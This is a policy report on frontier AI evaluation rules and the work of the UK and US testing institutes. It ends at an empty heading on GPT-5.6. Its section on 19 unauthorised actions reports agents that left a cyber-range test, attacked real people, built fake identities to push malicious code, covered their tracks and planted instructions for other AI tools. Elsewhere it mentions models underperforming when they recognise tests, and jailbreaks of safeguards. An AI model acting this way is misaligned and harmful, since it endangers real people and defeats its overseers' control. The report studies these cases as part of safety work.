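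Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that California's reports go to the public, whereas the EU's comparable disclosures go to regulators. Outsiders can criticise a Californian report, but the developer may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. The AI Office gets the Model Report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions, but outsiders see at most a summary.

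Critics think disclosure is not enough. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the law with ten principles for governing AI and found only partial or vague alignment. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that without outside verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The advocacy group cites California's expert report on frontier AI, which used the tobacco industry as an example of companies distorting public understanding.

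These criticisms are fair if the aim is to raise the standard of testing at the best labs, but the legislature had a more modest aim. It stated in SB 53 that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, and that the problem was inconsistent and insufficient reporting by some developers. We should therefore expect the law to have its largest effect on the labs that disclosed the least.

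### Illinois and the search for an audit standard

California nearly required audits too. A version of SB 53 described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee would have required outside auditors to check each year, from 2030, whether developers complied with their own safety protocols. The 2030 start was meant to give a young auditing industry time to grow. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York dropped its own audit requirement after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

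Illinois kept its version and became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. The Stern Center describes a fierce lobbying campaign by technology companies, which Anthropic and OpenAI did not join. Their absence suggests that at least some leading labs considered such audits tolerable.

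The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. According to Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give its auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of its published documents. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied with the law's framework requirements. It also makes recommendations (DLA Piper, 2026).

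Outside evaluators under the EU Code test the model, but the Illinois auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework, and might do so from records and interviews without running any tests. A lab with an undemanding framework could therefore pass easily. The audit is most valuable where the framework contains a precise commitment, such as testing after every fourfold increase in compute, because an auditor can look up the dates.

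Illinois law requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Financial auditors have long-established standards of this kind, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls those for frontier AI "nascent". Outside assessors now mostly rely on public information. When labs give them private access, they usually do so under individual contracts that let the lab influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

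Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly examine particular systems. This is the best of current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the starting point for all frontier developers. At the next level, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, auditors see more private information and examine the company as a whole. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally possible.

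They also want a body to oversee AI auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit American listed companies. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and standard contracts would make it harder for labs to shop around for a lenient auditor. Audit findings would expire when the facts behind them changed, since a conclusion about a model can be out of date within days of an update. Illinois's yearly cycle suits slow-moving matters such as governance better than models that change every few weeks.

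Some labs had accepted a version of this requirement before Illinois acted. Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), part of a comparison of AI developers by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that OpenAI's framework required regular independent audits of the security controls for its "High" capability models. Two other frameworks mentioned no internal or external audits, so the Illinois requirement would be new for labs like those.

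### China's fixed pass marks

In China, officials write the test themselves. The State Administration for Market Regulation's national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It supports the registration and testing of public services that can shape opinion or mobilise people. At least 90% of a model's sampled answers must be free of 31 listed types of risk.

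The first types on the list include incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the national image and the promotion of ethnic hatred. Others cover discrimination, breaches of commercial law and violations of individual rights. None explicitly names help with biological weapons or loss of control, so the standard overlaps little with the EU's list of dangers.

An appendix of reference methods explains how to run the tests. The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions and updates it every month. The bank must include at least 50 questions for each of 17 political and discriminatory risks and at least 20 for each of the other 14. These minimums account for 1,130 of the questions. People then judge the answers to at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and keyword filters or other software check at least 1,000 more. Both checks have to reach 90%.

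The provider also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. Testers draw at least 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The 5% limit stops a provider from passing by making its model refuse everything, including ordinary questions about China's history, geography or beliefs.

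The great advantage of fixed numbers is that a provider can tell exactly whether it has passed. But passing depends partly on which questions are sampled. If 89% of a model's answers would be acceptable across a very large question bank, it still has about a one-in-six chance of reaching 90% on a random sample of 1,000 questions.

An average is also a poor measure of rare but very serious dangers. A model could give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. That may be tolerable if the answers are rude or inaccurate, but a single correct set of instructions for a biological weapon could do more harm than all the others.

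Companies also helped to write this standard, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek. In their introduction to the State Administration for Market Regulation's text, CSET's translators doubt that the authorities can enforce its stricter measures, because competition is fierce and Chinese companies update their models quickly.

| Rule | What the developer must do | Standard for the tests | Outside check | Source |
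|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Assess risks and send a Model Report | State of the art; no fixed tests | Independent evaluators, with two exceptions | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | Publish a transparency report | None beyond the lab's own framework | None required; the report states any involvement | California Legislature |
| Illinois SB 315 | Undergo a yearly audit from 2028 | The lab's own framework | Independent auditor | DLA Piper, Wilson Sonsini |
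| China's national standard | Test the content of answers | 90% acceptable; 95% refusal; 5% over-refusal | Optional reference for outside assessors | State Administration for Market Regulation |

### Are evaluations mature enough for law?

The main objection to any legal duty to test is that the science is too young. A test may find no dangerous capability only because the testers elicited it badly, or because the model recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. Tests also become outdated quickly. Developers can train models to do well on them, and a test that separated strong models from weak ones last year may be too easy this year. If a statute named particular tests, labs might have to keep running them after they had stopped being informative, using staff who could have been developing better ones.

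The Code partly reflects this. It requires a safety margin that allows for poor elicitation and for the past accuracy of similar assessments, but it deliberately does not prescribe tests. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) said not to expect fixed performance indicators (KPIs) in the final version, and it strengthened the reporting duties instead.

The final Code relies on the phrase "state of the art", which it defines as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, beyond accepted best practice among developers. The duty therefore becomes more demanding as methods improve, even if the text stays the same. A lab can use a less advanced method if that method conclusively rules out the risk.

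The drawback is that labs can't be sure which tests are sufficient. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) reviewed more than 40 regulatory documents and found that they gave companies detailed structures for risk assessment but too little practical guidance. Experts can also disagree about the state of the art, particularly in a field this new. One might favour an uplift study with novices in a real laboratory, which is slow and expensive, while another might think a set of hard, expert-level questions is almost as informative. The Code requires a lab to keep a justification for its choice and show it to the AI Office on request. How strict this duty is in practice will largely depend on how willing and able the Office is to enforce it.

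On balance, the immaturity of evaluations is a good reason not to set fixed pass marks for catastrophic risks, but a weaker reason not to require testing at all. Labs already use these tests to decide whether to release models, and showing the results to a regulator does not make the tests less reliable. The more serious danger is that a company will treat a negative result from a weak test as proof of safety because the law required the test. The Code's safety margins and open-ended testing reduce that danger, but only if developers take them seriously.

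### Have the labs changed their tests?

If the rules changed testing, we would expect labs' system cards to cover new risks, name new outside evaluators, describe tougher tests of safeguards, or cite the law in their explanations. The EU's duties for systemic-risk models began on 2 August 2025, so it is natural to compare cards from before and after that date.

Labs were testing for loss of control before the duties applied. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, reported tests for deception, sabotage and self-preservation. Apollo Research, an outside group, had tested an early version and advised against releasing it. OpenAI's system card for o3, from April 2025, named Apollo and METR, another independent evaluator. Both labs were therefore already using outside evaluators. The third draft of the Code had been public since March, so they may have anticipated some of its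 requirements, but both had worked with outside testers since 2023. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025.

Harmful manipulation is a better test case for the law's influence, because the labs moved in different directions. OpenAI had tracked persuasion since 2023 but dropped it from the main categories of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, about three months before the final Code listed manipulation among the risks that signatories must assess. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 and reported tests for it with Gemini 3 Pro in November. The timing is consistent with the Code having influenced Google, which had signed it. However, Google described the addition as a product of its own research on manipulation, so the timing alone doesn't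 establish that the Code prompted it.

OpenAI also signed the Code, so it must assess manipulation for the AI Office whether or not its public framework tracks that risk. A system card that omits a test is therefore weak evidence that the lab did not run it.

Some evidence of labs' elicitation practices is public. Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' models with the Code's terms in November 2025. It noted flexible limits on the length of cyber tests and weapons-related results that counted as a success if any of five attempts succeeded. Both practices fit the Code, but a competent tester would use them without it.

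Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) makes the same kind of comparison for outside evaluators. Of the five Western models in these comparisons, only GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the duties began. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 and xAI's Grok 4 were already on the market, so a gap between one of those models and the Code is weak evidence of how its developer responded to the law.

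There is more evidence that the Code changed how labs document their tests. Within five weeks of its publication, METR (2025) released a free template for a compliant safety framework, with sections on evaluation standards, "similarly safe or safer models" and when a lab expects to reach higher risk tiers. But in July 2025, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the Code's measures with existing industry practices. A lab could use a template like METR's to reorganise tests it already ran under new headings.

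The Code's most distinctive requirements are also the hardest for outsiders to check. These include the 20 business days for evaluators, the random samples and the written conditions under which a lab would change its mind. Evidence about them is mainly in the Model Reports, so the AI Office can see much better than the public whether testing improved.

The public comparisons also stop in November 2025, before the Commission could enforce the rules. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission's powers to demand information, gain access to models and order recalls began on 2 August 2026, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The comparisons therefore cannot show whether labs test more thoroughly now that the Commission can act against them.

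## What do government AI institutes test, and do labs act on the results?

The EU's AI Office learns about a model mainly from its developer's report. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) run their own tests, often before a model's public release. Neither institute can block a release or order a lab to fix a flaw, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed their safeguards because of what the institutes found.

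### Testing by agreement

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, its first task was to test advanced models for harmful capabilities before and after release. It has no regulatory powers and has not asked for any. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), the institute wrote that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. It wants to work out good practice with them, which might later inform formal technical standards.

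CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the US Commerce Department. It began under Joe Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and NIST says it was re-established as CAISI in June 2025. The Trump administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that Congress has never written the center's duties into law, and that neither federal agencies nor labs have to listen to it.

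CAISI sees unreleased models because labs have agreed to show them. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the testing focuses on national security, particularly cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Transformer reports that later in May, the Commerce Department removed its website's description of the three new agreements without explanation. The removal left outsiders with less information about the agreements' terms, but it doesn't mean the agreements ended.

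Meta was the most prominent lab missing from the list. *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (Hale, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the White House was pressing Meta to submit its models for review, as its competitors did. On 4 August Meta attended the White House meeting where, according to Nolan, the companies present accepted the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409. A mix of officials will run the framework's reviews, so Meta's acceptance is not evidence that it signed a testing agreement with CAISI.

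Federal testing was still called voluntary in the summer of 2026, but labs now had reason to fear the consequences of refusing what had been an offer in 2024. The government had just used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* concluded that labs now had to keep the government happy.

Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the model went offline, but that its evaluations barely influenced the decision.

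### What the testers can see

Testers with access to more than the public version of a model can better tell whether it lacks a dangerous ability or whether refusals and filters are hiding one. This makes them less likely to miss a real danger or report one that doesn't exist.

The two institutes have had deeper access than most outside evaluators, who usually get less technical information and less time. In its September 2025 account of its work with them, OpenAI wrote that it gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models trained to answer without refusing. It also let the testers switch off some protections and read the reasoning of the system that monitors for dangerous requests. Anthropic described a similar arrangement that month, in which both institutes could test several configurations of its safeguards before release, with access to internal documents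 and the scores its filters assigned to each exchange.

Timing limits what a lab can do with a result. Engineers can often repair a filter in a few days, but a problem that comes from training may take weeks to fix, and by then the company may have announced a launch date. Under the new American framework, officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible, according to Nolan. Testing at that stage is more realistic because the model is nearly the same as the one customers will get, but it leaves the lab less time for anything beyond repairs to the safeguards.

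### Money, staff and number of tests

CAISI's budget is small for the work it is expected to do. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts it at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer puts it at $15 million by including half of a two-year government loan, and says the British institute gets almost six times that. Both comparisons imply that Britain spends roughly $80 million to $90 million a year on its institute. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that CAISI would need $84 million a year to carry out its part of Trump's AI action plan, according to Axios. A bill in the House of Representatives would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million.

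Transformer describes CAISI's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, but its leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as director. Burns's successor resigned within months. In November the center still had no permanent leader, and the head of NIST was filling in.

CAISI had probably completed more than 40 model evaluations by 2026, most of them unpublished. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) reported that CAISI had published more than 40, but NIST's own notices include only a handful of model assessments, most of them of Chinese models, so the figure probably refers to completed evaluations.

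Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* gives an older British count of 1.8 million attempts, across 22 models, to break safeguards or make models do forbidden tasks. The attempts produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, and testers got past every model's safeguards. If each harmful behaviour came from a separate attempt, about 3.4% of attempts succeeded. At that rate, 20 independent attempts would give about a 50% chance of at least one success. At the time of the count, UK AISI had published detailed evaluations of only two models.

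| | UK AISI | CAISI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Commerce Department | AISI, Transformer |
| Yearly funding | Roughly $80–90 million, from the comparisons above | $10 million, or $15 million with the loan | ABC News, Transformer |
| Staff | More than three times CAISI's | Less than a third of UK AISI's | Transformer |
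| Reported testing | 22 models (older count) | More than 40 evaluations | Raconteur, The Standing |
| Power to block a release | None | None | Transformer |

### Findings that led to a fix

In the clearest example, from July 2025, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use a computer on a customer's behalf. A skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the computer in the agent's session and impersonate the customer on websites where the customer was logged in. OpenAI's engineers at first thought that other protections made the flaws harmless. CAISI then built an attack that worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

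CAISI's demonstration probably led OpenAI to fix the flaws sooner, because OpenAI's own staff had considered them and underestimated them.

UK AISI's work with OpenAI was slower and broader. From May 2025, the institute attacked the safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to develop biological weapons, and it sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI wrote that some led to engineering fixes, some to changes in how it enforced its policies, and some to further training of its filters.

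At Anthropic, the two institutes tested successive versions of the filters that protect Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. They reported several weaknesses, which Anthropic fixed. One was a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguard system because a patch for that method alone would have left related attacks open. This was the deepest change to engineering practice among the cases the two labs described.

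No law required these tests. UK AISI started testing OpenAI's biological safeguards about three months before the EU's duties for systemic-risk models began, and California had not yet passed SB 53. The fixes came from voluntary cooperation with a government body, which is a weaker instrument than a statute but had a more visible effect on these products.

The evidence comes from the labs, though, and they had good reason to describe successes. Neither account lists findings the company rejected or left for later. All the fixes also concern safeguards and security, which a lab can improve without giving up a launch. None of these cases shows a lab cancelling a release because an institute found the model itself too capable, which would be a much harder test of whether labs follow the institutes' advice.

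Labs continued to credit UK AISI in 2026. According to Transformer, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found fewer, or it may have reported them privately. Listing a vulnerability in a system card does not establish that the lab fixed it before release.

Some findings have no quick fix. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported, based on tests of models before release, that several properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening. This affects a common safeguard, since developers often use one model to check another's actions and written reasoning. A lab can repair a faulty filter in a day, but it might have to change how it trains its models to reverse a trend like this.

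### The 19 unauthorised actions

In July 2026 one of UK AISI's own tests went wrong. The institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an AI agent tries to solve a hacking challenge. It ran seven models a total of 122 times. AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August, that agents had left the simulated exercise in 10 of those runs and targeted real people and organisations on the internet. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

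In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

Other actions included sending harmful files to real people and planting instructions for other companies' AI coding tools to find. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but it admitted that in several cases this had depended on alert people rather than a reliable technical barrier.

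The agents were active from 25 to 28 July. Nobody was watching their actions in real time, and the institute noticed only when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. It then stopped all the runs within an hour.

UK AISI gives the number of runs for the two models involved, which allows a rough comparison:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Share |
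|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

These percentages are not estimates of how often the models would do this elsewhere. The runs were not independent, since later agents reused what earlier ones had left. The five other models had no incidents, but this is weak evidence that they are safer because they averaged only about nine runs each. A model that misbehaved in 10% of runs would still have about a 39% chance of having no incidents in nine runs.

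The test conditions also made trouble more likely. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, its usual practice when measuring the most a model could do. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the challenge appear impossible within the rules. Out-Law notes that nobody had told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. The software developer Simon Willison was surprised that UK AISI had not restricted the agents' network access, and thought attacks on real targets were an entirely unsurprising result.

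Willison's criticism of the institute's precautions is fair, but the set-up doesn't fully explain the models' behaviour. Some agents attacked real targets even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues later recreated the situation in simulation for UK AISI (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

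Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in an evaluation as important evidence of a fault, even if the model wrote that it thought the situation was fake. Labs could otherwise use such statements to dismiss bad results from their own tests.

### What changed afterwards

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised tighter control of internet access, live monitoring that can block an agent's actions, and better-designed tests, including checks that an agent can solve each task by the intended route. It also planned an outside review by METR and began auditing its earlier evaluations for similar behaviour.

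By 1 October the institute had made the three changes with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It could then resume most of its testing. One of the few bodies able to run the most dangerous cyber tests had not run them for about two months. Labs that relied on its results would have had to find another tester or go without the tests.

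The institute documented its corrections more fully than labs usually document theirs. It published what went wrong, listed the changes it would make, and reported about two months later on whether it had made them.

It is less clear whether Anthropic fixed the problem in its models. Anthropic did its own analysis of Mythos 5's behaviour, and both it and UK AISI found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models recognising that they were in a test. If the models were only recognising the test, a better score would not mean that Anthropic had solved the problem. Such a finding is much harder to follow up than a software flaw, which a tester can check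 by repeating the attack.

Other testers and labs disclosed similar incidents that summer. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second testing organisation came forward on the same day as UK AISI.

### What the public gets to see

In June 2026 the White House told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, described this as a pause while agencies put Executive Order 14409 into effect. But the administration presented its framework to the companies in early August, and three months later ABC News was still reporting that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

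The halt was not complete. NIST's notices include assessments, published after the White House gave its instruction, of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two models from the Chinese company Z.ai. They also include new draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks. In July, CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from China's Moonshot AI. They found that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations, according to a letter by Representative Ro Khanna (2026).

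The public can therefore read about CAISI's tests of some Chinese models but learns little about its reviews of American ones. Yet CAISI has more influence over American models, because it works directly with the labs, which can act on a private report before launch. It can test a Chinese model once the weights are public, but by then users may have copies that the developer can no longer fix.

Members of both parties objected to the loss of information. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked two White House officials to let the center publish again (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Khanna, a Democrat, complained that the center no longer reported on political manipulation in Chinese models' answers.

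Institutes have a reasonable case for some secrecy. A detailed report on an unpatched weakness could help attackers, and labs would share less if they expected every result to be published. But these are reasons to delay or redact reports, rather than withhold them entirely. An institute could publish how many serious flaws it had found in a model, how many the lab had fixed by launch and how long the fixes took, without describing any attacks.

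### How much should anyone rely on the institutes?

The best argument for government testers is that they know things the labs don't. In 2024 UK AISI argued that state evaluators could use national-security expertise unavailable to others. For example, a test of whether a model will help with biological weapons is more informative if its designers know where real weapons programmes have struggled, and governments keep much of that knowledge secret. The institutes can also give competing labs' models the same test. The July incident shows the value of this, because a lab testing only its own model could not have seen that Mythos 5 behaved differently from the others.

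The institutes' dependence on the labs is a weakness. A lab can limit or withdraw access, so an institute has a reason to avoid embarrassing a company whose next model it wants to test. It's hard to find direct evidence that this has softened any results. UK AISI named Anthropic's model as the source of 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. But it would have found it hard to keep this quiet, because the agents had contacted outsiders and the institute had to notify GitHub, the platform the agents used.

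CAISI also faces pressure from its own government. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing a report by The Information. A White House official said the move was necessary because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Supporters think the move could bring the center more attention and money. Critics fear that officials will alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry.

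In the classified review under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns that no qualified outsider can catch a mistake.

The lack of follow-up reporting is the largest gap in the evidence about the labs. The 2025 accounts show that an institute can get a product changed within a day when the flaw is specific and easy to fix, but not how often labs accept advice that would mean missing a launch date or giving up a profitable feature. The institutes could answer that from their own records, but outsiders mostly see the cases labs choose to describe.

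## Do the rules decide who gets a model, and when?

A lab can give a new model to its own staff, to a few vetted partners or to everyone, with different safeguards for each of these deployment tiers. No American or European statute defines the tiers or assigns models to them, so the decision formally belongs to the lab. In June 2026, though, the US government twice influenced who could use leading models. It ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and two weeks later OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies at the government's request.

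### How labs set the tiers

Labs' safety frameworks use capability test results to determine which protections a model needs. At OpenAI, a model rated "High" needs safeguards against the relevant danger before release, and a "Critical" model also needs stronger safeguards during development. Restricting access is one such safeguard. If a lab can't block attackers without also blocking defenders, it can reserve the most sensitive abilities for customers it has checked.

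Similarly, the EU's Code of Practice lists staged access, such as starting with vetted users, as an example of a mitigation a developer might choose. A signatory could add filters or retrain the model instead. California requires developers to disclose any general restrictions on a model's use, but doesn't require them to have any.

Anthropic's current models show how the tiers work. On 9 November 2026, the company released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

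Anthropic introduced this arrangement in June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The public got Fable 5 with every safeguard on, while members of Project Glasswing, a programme for cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, got Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned a tier for selected biology researchers that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones.

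The tiers depend on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the answer comes from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user is notified. The classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model through distillation. At launch, they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

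Most of those interventions probably affected harmless users. Suppose that one session in 10,000 is an attempted attack, and that the classifiers catch every attack and flag the full 5% of sessions. Out of a million sessions, they would flag 50,000, and only 100 of those would be attacks. Anthropic deliberately accepts many such errors by setting the classifiers to block requests that are likely to be harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still doesn't reach anything dangerous. It calls this buffer a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

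A classifier also can't tell who is asking. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups:

- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which Fable 5 should always block
- high-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), which security professionals also need
- low-risk dual uses, such as finding flaws that other models can already find, which Fable 5 often allows but still blocks in many cases
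- benign uses, such as debugging, which it should allow.

The same high-risk dual-use request can come from someone planning harm or from someone authorized to do the work. Anthropic expects to block these requests on Fable 5 until it can better limit access to users it knows are legitimate.

OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in which individuals verify their identity and organisations apply for their teams. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes more permissive settings that let these users do work such as analysing malware and checking that a software patch closes a flaw. Users must turn on stronger account security to keep access to the most capable cyber models, and OpenAI continues to monitor what they do.

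Anthropic staged access to a model before the government set up its scheme. In April 2026, about two months before Trump signed Executive Order 14409, it gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to Glasswing partners. According to Nextgov's *OpenAI’s advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* (2026), the order stemmed largely from concern about Mythos.

Anthropic's rules on customer data also date back to 2023, when the company planned to keep records for at least 30 days once its models became dangerous enough. It now keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, so that it can find attacks spread over many requests.

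### What the executive order adds

Executive Order 14409 gives the government up to 30 days' access to a covered frontier model before a lab's other outside users get it. A developer can ask officials whether a model in development crosses the National Security Agency's classified cyber threshold. Officials and the developer jointly choose the trusted partners who get access next.

A lab that wanted to give a covered model to its partners on 31 October could therefore give it to the government on 1 October. The order sets no period between the partners' access and the public launch, so the total wait can be longer than 30 days. An unsigned draft would have given the government 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

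Participation is voluntary, and the Federal Register text commits the government to protecting a lab's confidential information and intellectual property. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), from the law firm Skadden, nonetheless advised developers to consider whether to include the 30 days in their release timelines. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), from the law firm Ropes & Gray, warned that the review periods and the trusted-partner tier could become expectations that companies had to meet in practice.

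The clause that rules out mandatory licensing applies only to what that section of the order authorises. The government keeps its powers under other laws, including export controls, which restrict who can receive or use a technology. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic.

### Claude Fable 5: three days on the market

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic said the US government, UK AISI and other outside testers had already spent thousands of hours attacking the models without finding a universal jailbreak (Quartz, 2026). UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

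On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to immediately stop foreign nationals from using either model, in the United States or abroad. The order covered the company's own non-citizen staff, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, so it suspended both models for everybody.

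A report by Amazon researchers had prompted the order. They had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case the model wrote code that showed how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes how serious this was. When Anthropic repeated the tests, weaker models such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could also write the exploit, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

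If Anthropic is right, the researchers entered the safety margin without reaching the abilities that made Mythos dangerous. The company called the shutdown "a misunderstanding" (TechRadar, *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*) but did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe releases.

It still led Anthropic, working with the government, to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

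The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

Anthropic made several commitments to the government at the same time. It will give officials expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and assign technical staff to help test them. It will tell the government about significant jailbreaks and misuse, and share the fixes so that officials can test them independently. It also promised to provide computing power and dedicated teams for joint research, and to work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard. Bove (2026) described the result as "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

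Anthropic presents the new classifier as its response to the order, and the controls ended soon after, so the order very probably caused this change. Anthropic does not, however, call the classifier a formal condition of getting Fable 5 back. The wider commitments are harder to attribute to the order, because Anthropic had worked with US officials on testing before release for nearly two years and described the commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals.

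### GPT-5.6: a launch with about 20 customers

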